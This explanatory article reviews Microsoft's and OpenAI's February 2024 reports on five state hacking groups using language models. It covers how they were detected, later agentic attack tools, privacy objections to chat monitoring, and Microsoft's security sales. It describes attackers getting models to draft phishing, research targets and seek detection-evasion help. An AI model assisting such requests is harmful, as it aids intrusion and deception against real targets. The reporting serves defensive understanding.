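# Reception and criticism of Microsoft's reports on state hackers' AI use

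## What Microsoft and OpenAI reported in February 2024

On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had caught five hacking groups using large language models (LLMs) and had closed their accounts. LLMs, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions and write prose and code. Microsoft linked the groups to the governments of Russia, North Korea, Iran and China. The companies said the hackers had mostly used the models to look things up, translate, write and fix short programs, and draft messages meant to deceive people.

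In *Microsoft says it caught hackers from China, Russia and Iran using its AI tools*, Satter (2024) noted for Reuters that Western security officials had been warning since 2023 that hackers were misusing such tools, but had given few specifics. Bob Rotsted, who led OpenAI's work on cybersecurity threats, told Reuters that the February 2024 disclosure was "one of the first, if not the first" times an AI company had publicly discussed how hackers use AI.

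The announcement got wide coverage and a fair amount of criticism. Some readers thought the hackers' uses of AI were too ordinary to deserve the attention. Others objected to Microsoft as the source because it monitors the people who use its AI, sells security products, and had been hacked by state hackers itself.

### The documents

The fullest account is *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI*, a technical post by Microsoft Threat Intelligence, the team that tracks hacking groups and publishes findings about them. It profiles each group, sets out new company principles and lists attack methods in an appendix. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) is much shorter. It describes each group's activity in one sentence, confirms that OpenAI had closed the accounts it identified, and links to Microsoft's post for the technical detail. These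 two posts (together, the February 2024 reports) are the source of the findings.

Microsoft published a third document the same day, aimed more at managers than at analysts. *Navigating cyberthreats and strengthening defenses in the era of AI* (2024) is the sixth issue of Cyber Signals, the company's illustrated security briefing. It repeats the findings in brief and adds no evidence about the five groups. Much of the rest concerns fraud and advice to companies. Microsoft warned that three seconds of recorded speech can be enough to train an imitation of someone's voice, and it recommended Copilot for Security, its AI assistant for security staff, which customers were then testing.

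The two companies were business partners. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in 2019 and 2021, and it announced a further "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment" in January 2023 (Microsoft, 2023). Pashankar's *Nation-State Hackers Use AI to Boost Cyber Operations* (2024) gave the total as $13 billion. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, sold access to OpenAI's models through its Azure OpenAI Service, and built the models into its own products.

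### How Microsoft names hacking groups

Security companies use the term "threat actor" for a person or group that carries out hostile cyber operations. At the time of the announcement, Microsoft tracked more than 300, including 160 it classed as nation-state actors. Since April 2023 it has named them after weather. Microsoft (2023) explained that the second word of a name is a family name showing where it thinks the group comes from: Blizzard for Russia, Sleet for North Korea, Sandstorm for Iran and Typhoon for China. Criminal gangs that hack for money get the family name Tempest. The first word distinguishes groups within a family. When Microsoft cannot yet say with high confidence who is behind a cluster of activity, it temporarily labels the cluster "Storm" followed by a four-digit number.

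Before 2023 Microsoft named groups after chemical elements, and other security companies use their own naming schemes, so one group can have half a dozen names. Press reports on the announcement mixed names from different schemes. The table gives the names in Microsoft's post. Microsoft wrote that its groups "overlap" with those that other researchers track, not that they are identical.

| Microsoft's name | Tied by Microsoft to | Older Microsoft name | Overlapping names elsewhere |
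|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russia: Unit 26165 of the GRU, the military intelligence service | Strontium | APT28, Fancy Bear |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Thallium | Kimsuky, Velvet Chollima |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran: probably the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps | Curium | Tortoiseshell, Imperial Kitten, Yellow Liderc |
| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Chromium | Aquatic Panda, ControlX, RedHotel, Bronze University |
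| Salmon Typhoon | China | Sodium | APT4, Maverick Panda |

### What the five groups did

Forest Blizzard has targeted governments, energy and transport companies and defence firms, and has been very active against organisations connected with the war in Ukraine. It asked the models about satellite communication protocols, radar imaging and related technical parameters. Microsoft thought these questions might relate to conventional military operations in Ukraine. The group also wanted help writing basic scripts to automate tasks such as handling files, selecting data and running several processes at once. CyberScoop's *State-backed hackers are experimenting with OpenAI models* raised the possibility that the satellite research could support attacks on Ukraine's satellite links, a known target of Russian hackers. Microsoft's milder interpretation was that an adversary was trying out a new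 technology.

Members of Emerald Sleet pose as universities or non-governmental organisations and write to experts on North Korea, hoping they will reply with their views on policy. The group used the models to find think tanks and specialists to approach, and to draft text that Microsoft judged likely to be used in spear-phishing (deceptive messages written for a particular target). It also asked about publicly known software flaws, such as "Follina", a 2022 vulnerability in a diagnostic tool that comes with Windows.

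Most news stories picked up the example of the Iranian group, Crimson Sandstorm, which had a model write phishing emails. One email claimed to come from an international development agency, and another was meant to lure well-known feminists to a website the hackers had built. The group also asked for snippets of code for ordinary purposes such as building apps and collecting data from web pages. It tried to get help with avoiding detection on a computer it had broken into, such as how to switch off antivirus software through Windows settings or delete files once a program has closed. Microsoft described these as attempts and did not report whether the answers were useful.

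Charcoal Typhoon's known targets are mostly in Taiwan, Thailand, Mongolia, Malaysia, France and Nepal, and include people anywhere who oppose China's policies. OpenAI reported that the group used its models to research companies and security tools, debug code, generate scripts and write material probably meant for phishing. Microsoft also reported translation and requests about advanced commands and deeper system access, the kind of help an attacker needs after breaking in, but it described the group's activity overall as a "limited exploration".

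The second Chinese group, Salmon Typhoon, has a history of targeting US defence contractors, government agencies and makers of cryptographic technology. Through 2023 it used the models much like a search engine, asking about intelligence agencies, prominent people, regional politics and other hacking groups. It also used them to translate technical papers and computing terms and to research ways of hiding processes on a computer. The model refused when the group asked for help with potentially malicious code, the only refusal Microsoft recorded in the five profiles.

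Microsoft called the five profiles "a sample of observed activity", chosen to represent the methods that the industry would most need to track, so they don't show how many state hacking groups were using LLMs. The companies could also see activity only on their own models. CyberScoop noted that a group willing to experiment with closely watched tools like OpenAI's was probably also trying open-source models, which are harder to monitor.

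China's embassy in Washington rejected what it called "groundless smears and accusations". Russian, North Korean and Iranian officials did not immediately respond to Satter's questions.

### The list of nine methods

Microsoft sorted the groups' uses of AI under new labels for tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), the term security analysts use for how an attacker works. "LLM-informed reconnaissance", for example, covered research on targets and technologies, and "LLM-supported social engineering" covered help with deceiving people. Microsoft was working to get these labels into two public catalogues kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation: ATT&CK, which covers attack methods in general, and ATLAS, which covers threats to AI systems. Shared labels let a company that sees hackers misusing a model report it in terms that others recognise.

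The post ends with a list of nine such labels, which SC Media's *Microsoft, OpenAI reveal ChatGPT use by state-sponsored hackers* reprinted under a heading about nine new threat tactics. Microsoft drew up the list from its findings "as well as other potential misuse of AI", so it is not a tally of what the five groups had done, and their profiles use only five of the nine labels. Scripting help appears in all five profiles, reconnaissance in four, social engineering in three, and vulnerability research and detection evasion in one each. The four unused labels are for developing malicious tools, crafting payloads (the part of an attack that does the damage), bypassing security features such as two-factor authentication, and planning resources. The profiles also use two labels that are not on the list, for technical translation and for commands on a compromised system.

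### How the companies found the activity

Microsoft Threat Intelligence records which servers, internet addresses, and email and cloud accounts each hacking group uses, and its analysts and automated systems continually compare new activity with those records. Microsoft wrote that its February findings came from activity on infrastructure it had already linked to known groups in this way.

Microsoft then passed what it had seen to OpenAI, which looked for misuse on its own platform. As a hypothetical example, if someone reached ChatGPT through a server that had earlier sent Emerald Sleet's phishing emails, Microsoft could give OpenAI the server's address, and OpenAI could look for the account. OpenAI said in general terms that its investigators follow up leads, sometimes with the help of its own models, study how an adversary interacts with the platform, and try to judge its aims.

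Sherrod DeGrippo, Microsoft's director of threat intelligence strategy, told SC Media that Microsoft had found the activity in the same signals it normally uses to attribute attacks, and had worked with OpenAI "to build confidence in our findings". OpenAI then terminated the accounts it had identified, and Microsoft reported that all accounts and assets associated with the five groups had been disabled.

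Neither company's post includes the text of a hacker's prompt or a model's answer, or the number of accounts. Rotsted and Tom Burt, then Microsoft's vice president for customer security, would not tell Satter how many accounts the companies had suspended or how much activity they had seen. When SC Media asked OpenAI for more details, a spokesperson declined to add to its post.

### Microsoft's four principles

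Along with the findings, Microsoft announced four principles for dealing with hackers who use AI. They apply to state-backed hacking groups, groups that run persistent manipulation campaigns, and the criminal syndicates that Microsoft tracks.

- **Action against misuse.** When Microsoft detects such a group using its AI services, it will disrupt the activity, for example by disabling accounts, ending a service or limiting access.
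- **Notice to other providers.** When it detects a group using another company's AI, it will promptly tell that company and share the relevant data, so that the company can check the finding and act under its own policies.
- **Collaboration.** It will regularly exchange information with others about the use of AI by the groups it has detected.
- **Transparency.** It will inform the public about the misuse it finds in its own systems and about what it does in response, "as appropriate".

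Under the first principle, a group loses access because of who it is. Burt told Satter that, whether or not the hackers had broken a law or the terms of service, "we just don't want those actors" to have the technology. The ban did not cover Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Burt defended the stricter rule for AI by saying the technology was "both new and incredibly powerful".

OpenAI described a similar approach, with monitoring, information-sharing across the industry and public reporting "when warranted". It also promised to use what it learned from the hackers' behaviour to improve its models' safeguards.

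### The companies' own verdicts

Both companies played down the findings. Microsoft reported that it and OpenAI had "not identified significant attacks" that used the models they monitored closely, and that neither company had yet seen "particularly novel or unique" techniques in the hackers' use of AI. The activity Microsoft had seen was consistent with attackers treating AI as "another productivity tool". Burt told Reuters that the hackers had used the technology "like any other user".

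Before the announcement, OpenAI had worked with outside security experts on red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers and try to get harmful help from a system. The tests found that GPT-4, then the company's leading model, offered "only limited, incremental capabilities for malicious cybersecurity tasks" beyond what people could already do with public non-AI tools. OpenAI judged the five groups' activity consistent with that result.

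Later in 2024, in the episode *Black Basta and the Use of LLMs by Threat Actors* of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, the Microsoft researcher Anna Seitz gave much the same account of three of the groups. They were pursuing their usual targets by their usual methods, and using an LLM to speed up the work. Seitz expected this to make phishing emails harder to recognise, since clumsy language had often given them away. The advice to organisations was to continue using multifactor authentication, limiting access tightly, and training staff to spot fakes.

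## Were the hackers' uses of AI routine?

One common view of the February 2024 reports was that the hackers had used AI to save time on familiar tasks, as office workers do, and had gained no new kind of attack. This view started with Microsoft, which used the phrase "productivity tool" in its own post. CyberScoop began its story by calling LLMs "the latest hot productivity tool" for the world's most advanced hackers. In Computer Weekly's *Microsoft: Nation-state hackers are exploiting ChatGPT*, Neil Carpenter, an analyst at the security company Orca Security, took the findings to mean that state hackers were at an early stage with AI and had not yet gained any advanced techniques from it. He concluded that organisations with good security practices were already well placed.

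Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, and his co-author Barath Raghavan were blunter. In *Online Privacy and Overfishing*, which Schneier posted on his blog in June 2024, they called the hackers' uses of the tools "utterly predictable". They wrote that people in security had immediately wanted to know how Microsoft had found out. The remark is an aside in an essay about privacy, and they did not examine what the five groups had done. It is good evidence that the news surprised few specialists, but they were not arguing that the activity was harmless.

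Others who had expected hackers to use AI were more worried. Amit Yoran, chief executive of the security company Tenable, told the Associated Press that "of course" hostile groups were using LLMs, and compared the technology's release to opening Pandora's box. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, called the findings "very tangible evidence" of misuse that people in AI safety had warned about, such as help with spear-phishing.

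Edward Amoroso, a professor at New York University and former chief security officer of AT&T, made the strongest forecast. In Bajak's *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use generative AI* (2024), the same Associated Press story, he granted that LLMs might not look like an immediate threat but expected them to become "one of the most powerful weapons" in every state's military offence. Jen Easterly, then head of the US cybersecurity agency, had already told Congress in April 2023 that China and AI were the two "epoch-defining" threats.

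Amoroso gave no date for the forecast, and it is compatible with Microsoft's account of what hackers did in 2023. The disagreement is over how much that early activity mattered. Jones (2024) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft warn of state-linked actors' AI use* that analysts saw it as a precursor to something worse.

### Headlines and findings

Some press coverage went well beyond the findings. ITPro's *Microsoft and OpenAI warn state-backed threat actors are using generative AI* claimed in a longer headline that the hackers were using AI "en masse to wage cyber attacks", but the article began by describing groups "attempting to use" it. Microsoft had named five of the 160 state-backed groups it tracked. It called them a sample, but nothing in its post supports "en masse". ITPro also dated Salmon Typhoon's activity to 2024, while Microsoft had placed it in 2023.

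TechRadar ran the headline *State-sponsored hackers are having a blast with LLMs* and wrote that new tactics "could cause more damage than ever before", although Microsoft had reported no particularly novel techniques. TechRadar also credited one of Microsoft's findings to Google and wrote that the companies had disrupted "attacks", when they had closed accounts. Occupational Health & Safety's *Microsoft, OpenAI Shut Down State-Sponsored Hackers Using OpenAI LLMs* (2024) went furthest, claiming that the two companies had shut down the hacking groups themselves. The groups had only lost some accounts, and Microsoft was still tracking Emerald Sleet's use of AI in October 2026.

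Even careful accounts contained mistakes. Computer Weekly made clear that no significant attack had resulted from the hackers' use of AI, but wrote that Forest Blizzard had used LLMs to support cyberattacks on targets in Ukraine. Microsoft had connected the group's satellite and radar questions with conventional military operations, and described the rest only as generic research in support of the group's hacking.

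Anyone who read such headlines before the findings would have been disappointed. The complaint that the affair was overblown therefore applies more to some of the coverage than to the two companies' posts, which played the activity down. But Microsoft contributed to that impression by listing nine AI attack methods, more than it had seen the five groups use.

### Seventeen entries

Microsoft's profiles contain 17 entries, each of which puts a label on one kind of use by one group.

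| Kind of use | Entries | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Scripting | 5 | All five |
| Reconnaissance | 4 | Forest Blizzard, Emerald Sleet, Charcoal Typhoon, Salmon Typhoon |
| Social engineering | 3 | Emerald Sleet, Crimson Sandstorm, Charcoal Typhoon |
| Commands on a compromised system | 2 | Charcoal Typhoon, Salmon Typhoon |
| Vulnerability research | 1 | Emerald Sleet |
| Detection evasion | 1 | Crimson Sandstorm |
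| Technical translation | 1 | Salmon Typhoon |

Twelve of the 17 uses in the table are writing small programs, looking things up and drafting messages, which is what most people with a desk job do with a chatbot. This count supports the view that the hackers used AI as a productivity tool. However, the table shows the range of uses, not their volume. One entry could stand for a single question or for thousands, and Microsoft did not publish numbers.

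The labels make the activity look slightly tamer than it was. Microsoft wrote that Charcoal Typhoon had used LLMs to support tool development, but tool development is one of the four methods on its list with no entry. It classified Salmon Typhoon's request for potentially malicious code, which the model refused, as scripting. Crimson Sandstorm also tried to get help with avoiding detection, so three of the five groups had at least tried something that few office workers would ask for. It is unknown whether any of them got useful help.

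### Compared with a search engine

How much the models added depends on what the hackers could have found without them. When Emerald Sleet asked about the Follina flaw, security researchers had already published explanations that a web search for the name would have found. The model could still save the group some reading and answer follow-up questions.

Forest Blizzard's questions about satellite communication protocols and radar imaging are harder to judge. Much of the technical literature on both subjects is public, so a search engine would have found documents and an LLM would have explained them. But Microsoft also mentioned "specific technical parameters" without saying which ones. It published none of the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how far the questions went beyond textbook material. Salmon Typhoon's queries are the easiest to judge, since Microsoft itself compared them to web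 searches.

A small, week-long test in June 2023 provides a little evidence on this comparison. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, ran the test and described it in *Hacking with AI* (2024). Four people, three of whom had never written code, played online games that teach basic hacking skills, using either ChatGPT or Google Search on each level. They found ChatGPT much quicker for simple commands but less helpful on complicated tasks, and it made mistakes. One participant spent more than an hour on a wrong path because of an incorrect answer. In another case, ChatGPT tried to reverse a string of 30 characters and got 25 right, including those at both ends, so the error was easy to miss.

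We can infer little about trained state hackers from four novices using a 2023 model, because trained hackers need less help and are better at spotting errors. DFRLab relied on published research to assess the trained group, and concluded that an LLM connected to the internet might offer "a small speed improvement" over a person with a search engine, but not necessarily any new information. Experienced hackers also already had good tools for this work.

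However, the comparison with search fits only part of the table. It suits the entries for reconnaissance and vulnerability research, and ordinary translation software could have done much of the translating. Together, these uses account for six entries. Another eight are for scripts and deceptive messages, which a search engine doesn't write on request.

Research on AI-written phishing was mixed at the time. DFRLab cited two studies in which people clicked less often on links in LLM-written phishing emails than in human-written ones. The human writers were fairly expert, though, and DFRLab thought an LLM might still help people who write in a foreign language. A North Korean group writing to American professors would be in that position.

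### What the companies could see

Microsoft limited its statement that it had found no significant attacks to "the LLMs we monitor closely". Because the search began with the infrastructure of known groups, the companies would have missed unknown groups, known groups using new infrastructure, and anyone using a model run by someone else. Hackers also had good reason to take sensitive questions elsewhere. The absence of novel attacks in this sample is therefore weak evidence about what hackers were doing in general.

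Later events give some support to CyberScoop's suggestion that such groups were probably also trying open models, which people can run on their own computers. TechRadar's *Experts warn North Korean hackers are increasingly using AI* reported in August 2026 that Kimsuky, the group that overlaps with Microsoft's Emerald Sleet, had used local AI tools to avoid monitoring. OpenAI can't stop hackers from using such tools by closing their accounts.

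For 2023, though, this blind spot probably hid more about how much the hackers used AI than about how sophisticated their uses were. CyberScoop pointed out that OpenAI's models were among the most advanced available, and OpenAI had found in its own tests that GPT-4 gave attackers only limited help. A group that switched to a weaker open model for secrecy would usually have got worse answers. Extra training on a narrow task could have made up some of the difference. DFRLab thought this plausible for finding software flaws, but the studies it reviewed had not yet produced a model that found them reliably.

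### Routine work in bulk

"Routine" can mean familiar or unimportant, and the view that the hackers used AI as a productivity tool supports only the first meaning. Suppose one person in 200 falls for a phishing email. A team that writes 20 a day will fool one person every ten days on average. If an LLM lets the team send 2,000 a day of the same quality, the team will fool ten people a day without learning anything new.

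DFRLab expected criminals who will take any victim to gain the most from greater volume. A spy who wants one particular official's mailbox gains less, and Emerald Sleet has a limited number of North Korea experts to write to. This was a reasonable argument for staying calm about state hackers in 2024, but it is weaker for North Korea, whose hackers also steal money and so share some of the criminals' incentives.

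Microsoft's later research on North Korean IT workers shows how routine uses of AI can help a state-backed scheme. These workers, some of whom Microsoft tracks as Jasper Sleet and Coral Sleet, get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026) describes how they used AI to draw up lists of plausible names, fit CVs to job advertisements, alter photographs and disguise their voices in interviews. Once hired, they used it to answer colleagues' emails and to write code they could not easily have written themselves. Getting help with email is a routine use of AI, but it helped people working for the North Korean state keep their jobs and their legitimate access to company systems. Microsoft reported disrupting thousands of accounts connected with the scheme.

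Klepper reported in *Microsoft: Russia, China increasingly using AI to escalate cyberattacks on the US* that Microsoft had identified more than 200 cases of foreign adversaries using AI to make fake online content in July 2025, over twice the number for July 2024 and more than ten times the number seen in 2023. The count doesn't include break-ins, and part of the rise may come from Microsoft looking harder.

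In October 2026, Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) provided evidence closer to hacking. According to IntelFusions' summary, *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026), Microsoft found more than 100 PDF files that a group called Onyx Sleet had made in August and September to lure specific targets. The files' metadata showed that the group had produced dozens at a time within minutes, and Microsoft thought it highly likely that an AI system had written them. Another group, Jade Sleet, had posed as recruiters for three fake companies in one week in June.

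Microsoft placed the North Korean groups on a four-stage scale of AI adoption, and none was at the first, experimental stage. It put Jade Sleet, Coral Sleet and Jasper Sleet at the top stage, using AI throughout their work. Emerald Sleet, the only North Korean group in the February 2024 reports, was at the second stage, below the other seven groups ranked. The sample that people argued over in 2024 was evidently a poor guide to which groups would adopt AI most fully.

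### From assistants to agents

Later reports largely supported the judgement that AI had given hackers no new techniques. A study Google published in January 2025 also found that state hackers using its Gemini models were working faster but had not developed new capabilities. Microsoft's March 2026 post described AI as a "force multiplier" and said that people still chose the targets and decided when to attack. It also reused the Follina example from two years earlier.

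The range of uses had grown, however. Microsoft reported in the same post that Coral Sleet had used AI to write and rewrite parts of its malware, create new payloads, and set up fake company websites and the servers behind them. This is evidence for three of the four methods that had no entries in 2024, all except bypassing security features such as two-factor authentication. Some of Microsoft's evidence was indirect, such as emojis and chatty comments in Coral Sleet's code, which are typical of AI-written programs but don't prove that an AI wrote the code.

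A bigger change came with AI agents, systems that plan steps, use software tools and react to the results without a person prompting them each time. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign. Some outside researchers doubted that Claude had done as much on its own as Anthropic described, and complained that the company had published too little technical evidence for others to check its account. In March 2026 Microsoft said it had seen hackers experiment with agents but not use them on a large scale, which it attributed mainly to reliability problems and operational constraints.

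Eight months later, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had used ARTEX, an AI agent framework, in their operations. Two were North Korean and four were Chinese, and none had been among the five in February 2024. *Microsoft Says Chinese and North Korean State Hackers Are Now Running AI Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) described ARTEX, which appeared in July 2026, as open-source software for penetration testing, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Some of its agents plan an attack and others carry out the steps. In some cases, hackers went from a first probe to privileged access within minutes.

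Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) had already described one such operation. Attackers used ARTEX to search GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for secrets that applications use to identify themselves. AI agents then used the compromised applications to act inside the victims' organisations. The software was doing the hacking for the attackers, whereas in 2023 a hacker might ask a model for a script, check it and run it.

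Microsoft still described the six groups as using ARTEX to "accelerate their existing workflows", and according to Faisal it stressed that the framework brought no new attack techniques. Microsoft's own judgement of novelty has therefore barely changed since 2024. *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026), a Microsoft post from December, also emphasised speed, in this case in break-ins to Linux servers.

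One Google finding fits the old description less easily. Reddy (2026), in *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware*, reported that a suspected North Korean group had exploited AI coding assistants to distribute malware in attacks on cryptocurrency organisations. All nine methods on Microsoft's 2024 list involve hackers asking a model for help, which is different from using a coding assistant to spread malware.

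The other parts of the 2024 reading are now out of date. "Limited exploration" no longer describes groups that use AI throughout their work, and the claim that no significant attacks involve AI is hard to defend. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex*, noted press reports that attackers had allegedly used the Artex framework against the CIA and two other US intelligence bodies. Amoroso's forecast looks much more plausible than it did in February 2024. However, most of the public evidence concerns spying and theft, and Microsoft still judged in October 2026 that people were directing the North Korean operations.

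Carpenter's advice to stick to good security practice has partly held up. In a later column, *Once, cyber-attacks required great skill. AI is changing that*, Schneier discussed a warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance about AI models that can hack on their own, and observed that the agencies' recommendations were mostly the standard ones, offered with more urgency. Multifactor authentication still stops many attackers who have stolen a password, however fast they work. Defences that rely on an analyst noticing something odd and stepping in are more likely to fail when a break-in takes minutes.

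## Microsoft as monitor of AI users and seller of security tools

Microsoft caught the five groups using AI systems that it and OpenAI run, and it sells security products to the kinds of organisation these groups attack. Some critics said the companies must be reading people's conversations with chatbots, and others said Microsoft makes money from the problem it was warning about.

### The charge of spying

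On 20 February 2024, six days after the announcement, Schneier (2024) argued in *Microsoft Is Spying on Users of Its AI Tools* that the companies could only have known about the hackers by spying on chatbot sessions. He had not read the terms of service but was sure they allowed this, and he presumed that other AI companies did the same. He wrote that the spying was no surprise, "but this confirms it". Baldur Bjarnason (2024), a web developer in Iceland, linked to the post under the same title and called such monitoring inevitable with any cloud service. Bjarnason added that programmers who use AI coding assistants now do formerly private work in the cloud, where Microsoft can analyse it.

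Several commenters on Schneier's post thought "spying" was the wrong word. One compared the monitoring to an email provider scanning messages for spam. Another wrote that AI services use classifiers to score every query for signs of things like self-harm or hacking, and that a spike in the scores could start an investigation. A third suggested that Microsoft might have identified the hackers by other means and only then noticed that they were using LLMs. If so, the announcement proved less than Schneier's title implied.

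The third reader's guess was close to the method Microsoft described, which started from servers and accounts the company had already linked to known groups. A connection from a known hacker's server is enough to show that hackers are using the models, so Schneier was wrong that the companies had to look inside chatbot sessions to find out. Checking for such connections affects few other people.

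Microsoft knew that Crimson Sandstorm wanted an email to lure feminists to a website, and that Emerald Sleet had asked about a particular Windows flaw. It also knew that a model had refused Salmon Typhoon's request for code. Schneier was right on this point, because someone, or some program, must have read those prompts and at least one of the answers.

Starting from known infrastructure limits whose sessions the companies read much more than whose sessions they keep. To look up what a hacker typed last month, a provider must have saved the session before it knew the user was a hacker, which in practice means saving other people's sessions too. One commenter, who had read the terms of service some months earlier, recalled that they allowed the company to keep records for 30 days. Microsoft described Salmon Typhoon's use of the models "throughout 2023", so either the companies had followed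 that group for much of the year or they had kept some records for longer than a month.

Microsoft's monitoring also covered business customers. eDiscovery Today's *Microsoft Employees Might Review* (2024) summarised Casey Flaherty's reading of the fine print for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft promised not to pass customers' prompts to OpenAI or use them to improve its products, but the service included abuse monitoring, and Microsoft employees might review prompts and answers. Flaherty had assumed that trusting Microsoft with a company's AI was the same as trusting it with the company's stored files, but concluded that this was wrong.

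According to Çıtak (2025), in *OpenAI report reveals it scans chats to stop spies and criminals*, OpenAI has made clear that it monitors all chats for safety, including those of users who have opted out of having their conversations train future models. However, Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, examined five chatbot providers and concluded that users typically can't assess who may have access to their conversations.

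Providers also face pressure to do more about what they see in users' chats. In February 2026 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI officials to Ottawa to question them about how the company escalates dangerous cases, according to Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software. Schneier would welcome a company's decision to stop looking at chats, but the company could then no longer find dangerous cases in them.

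### Shifting baselines

The most common defence of Microsoft was that everyone expects a cloud provider to watch for abuse, so calling it spying is unfair. Schneier and Raghavan (2024) answered in *How Online Privacy Is Like Fishing* that this expectation is part of the problem. The essay first appeared in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, and Schneier also posted it on his blog as *Online Privacy and Overfishing*.

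The argument uses the idea of "shifting baseline syndrome", which the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described in 1995. Pauly noticed that researchers compared fish populations with their size when their own careers began. Each generation took a smaller population as normal, so nobody saw the whole decline. If a population falls by 80% during each of three generations of scientists, less than 1% of the original fish are left, but each generation has measured only an 80% fall.

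Schneier and Raghavan think the same has happened to privacy. Software once ran on people's own computers and sent nothing back to the company that made it. Most software now connects to its maker all the time, and people who grew up with it don't expect privacy. If surveillance lowers expectations, it can also weaken the legal case against surveillance in the United States, where the Supreme Court has long made the right to privacy depend on what a person can reasonably expect.

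This is a good answer to the defence as people usually put it. Travellers expect pickpockets in a crowded station, but that doesn't make picking pockets acceptable. However, the essay doesn't show that Microsoft and OpenAI went too far in this case. Someone who wanted the privacy standards of 1995 back could still be glad that a company had read the prompts of a Russian military hacking unit, since catching spies is among the better reasons a provider could have for reading a user's session.

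The essay proposes that regulators stop comparing each year with the last and work out what a healthy system would look like, one that respects privacy and still lets companies cover their costs. It does not discuss how long a provider should keep chats or how much evidence the provider should have before an employee opens one, although those rules would determine whether the monitoring in this case was excessive.

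The makers of Threema, a private messaging app, had the opposite objection. Threema's *Online privacy endangered species* called the fishing analogy powerful but said online privacy might be in an even worse state than it suggested. Threema has an obvious interest in saying so. Still, the essay's passing remark that companies track what people type into chatbots partly for advertising has held up well. Christakis described a service that personalises advertisements by default and, if its memory feature is also on, uses past chats to choose them.

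The analogy doesn't quite fit chatbots, because the best-known ones have always run on company servers and so were never private. People who want an unmonitored chatbot can run an open model themselves, as Kimsuky reportedly did.

### McGraw's question

The complaint about sales appeared on the day of the announcement, in Bajak's Associated Press story. Gary McGraw, a long-time security specialist who helped found the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, asked why the companies didn't build more secure models instead of "selling defensive tools for a problem they are helping to create".

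More secure models would have made little difference to most of what Microsoft found in 2023. A model that refused to translate technical papers or name think tanks would be much less useful to everyone else. Refusals are more useful against requests for malicious code, and the model refused the one from Salmon Typhoon.

McGraw's question is stronger when it concerns attacks on AI systems themselves, such as tricking a company's chatbot into revealing confidential data. The AP story introduced the quotation with a complaint about Microsoft "hawking" tools for such vulnerabilities. A company that sells a weak model and then charges to protect it profits from its own product's flaws. Copilot for Security is different because most of the attacks it helps security staff investigate are unrelated to flaws in LLMs.

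Microsoft also said that it was improving the protection of OpenAI's models and shaping their safeguards, which is what McGraw wanted. A company can do that and also sell defensive products, so the fair question is how Microsoft divides its effort between the two. Microsoft did not disclose this in its post.

Amit Yoran's remark about Pandora's box, which appeared just before McGraw's in the story, was a different criticism. It followed a paragraph about critics who thought OpenAI, Google and Meta had released their chatbots too hastily, with security as an afterthought. In Yoran's view, hackers had LLMs because companies had decided to release them. On that view, hackers would still have had the models even if Microsoft had stopped selling security products.

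### The product and the business behind it

Some evidence in the documents could point to a sales motive. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) opens by noting that attacks had become faster, larger and more sophisticated "alongside" the spread of AI, but its findings don't show that AI was the cause. In the next paragraph, Microsoft names Copilot for Security as one of the new tools that would "elevate defenders everywhere". The post doesn't mention the product again, and its profiles of the hackers contain no advertising.

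The shorter post that introduced the security briefing published the same day was more promotional. *Cyber Signals* reported that people using Copilot for Security were 44% more accurate across all tasks and finished 26% faster, citing a study by Microsoft itself. Microsoft had described the hackers' use of LLMs as "early-stage" and "incremental", so on the same day it presented the technology as having done little for attackers and a great deal for its customers. Both could be true, since the hackers were using general-purpose chatbots and the customers had a specialised product, but nobody had measured the hackers' speed.

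Copilot for Security, which Microsoft later renamed Security Copilot, went on sale on 1 April 2024, less than seven weeks after the announcement. *Microsoft Security Copilot to be available April 1 as a capacity-based service* (Foley, 2024) gave the price as $4 an hour for each unit of computing capacity. Microsoft recommended starting with at least three units, which would cost $12 an hour, or about $105,000 for a year of continuous use. Five days before the launch, the security news site Dark Reading ran an article by Microsoft on AI in cyberattacks, *Threat Report* (2024). Forrester's analysts joked in *Get Ready for Takeoff* that not even a late-night snowstorm could stop Microsoft's "pursuit of security revenue".

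In January 2021, Microsoft announced that its security business had passed $10 billion in revenue, after growing by more than 40% in a year (Microsoft, 2021). By August 2025 it was bringing in more than $20 billion, according to *Microsoft at Deutsche Bank's 2025 Technology Conference* (2025). The investor site MarketBeat put the figure for fiscal 2025 at about $37 billion. Microsoft doesn't report security as a separate segment, and the two figures may count different products, so the lower one is safer to use.

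Even $37 billion would have been only about 13% of Microsoft's revenue that year. For the following year, which ended in June 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported revenue of more than $331 billion. More than $214 billion of that came from its cloud business, which includes renting out AI models.

### What a motive can show

CPO Magazine's *Microsoft: State-Sponsored Hacking Groups Are Making Use of OpenAI Tools* called the February report both a "frank and useful assessment" and "something of an advertisement" for Microsoft's security business and its partnership with OpenAI. A report can be both useful and promotional, but outsiders still need to see the underlying data to check its findings.

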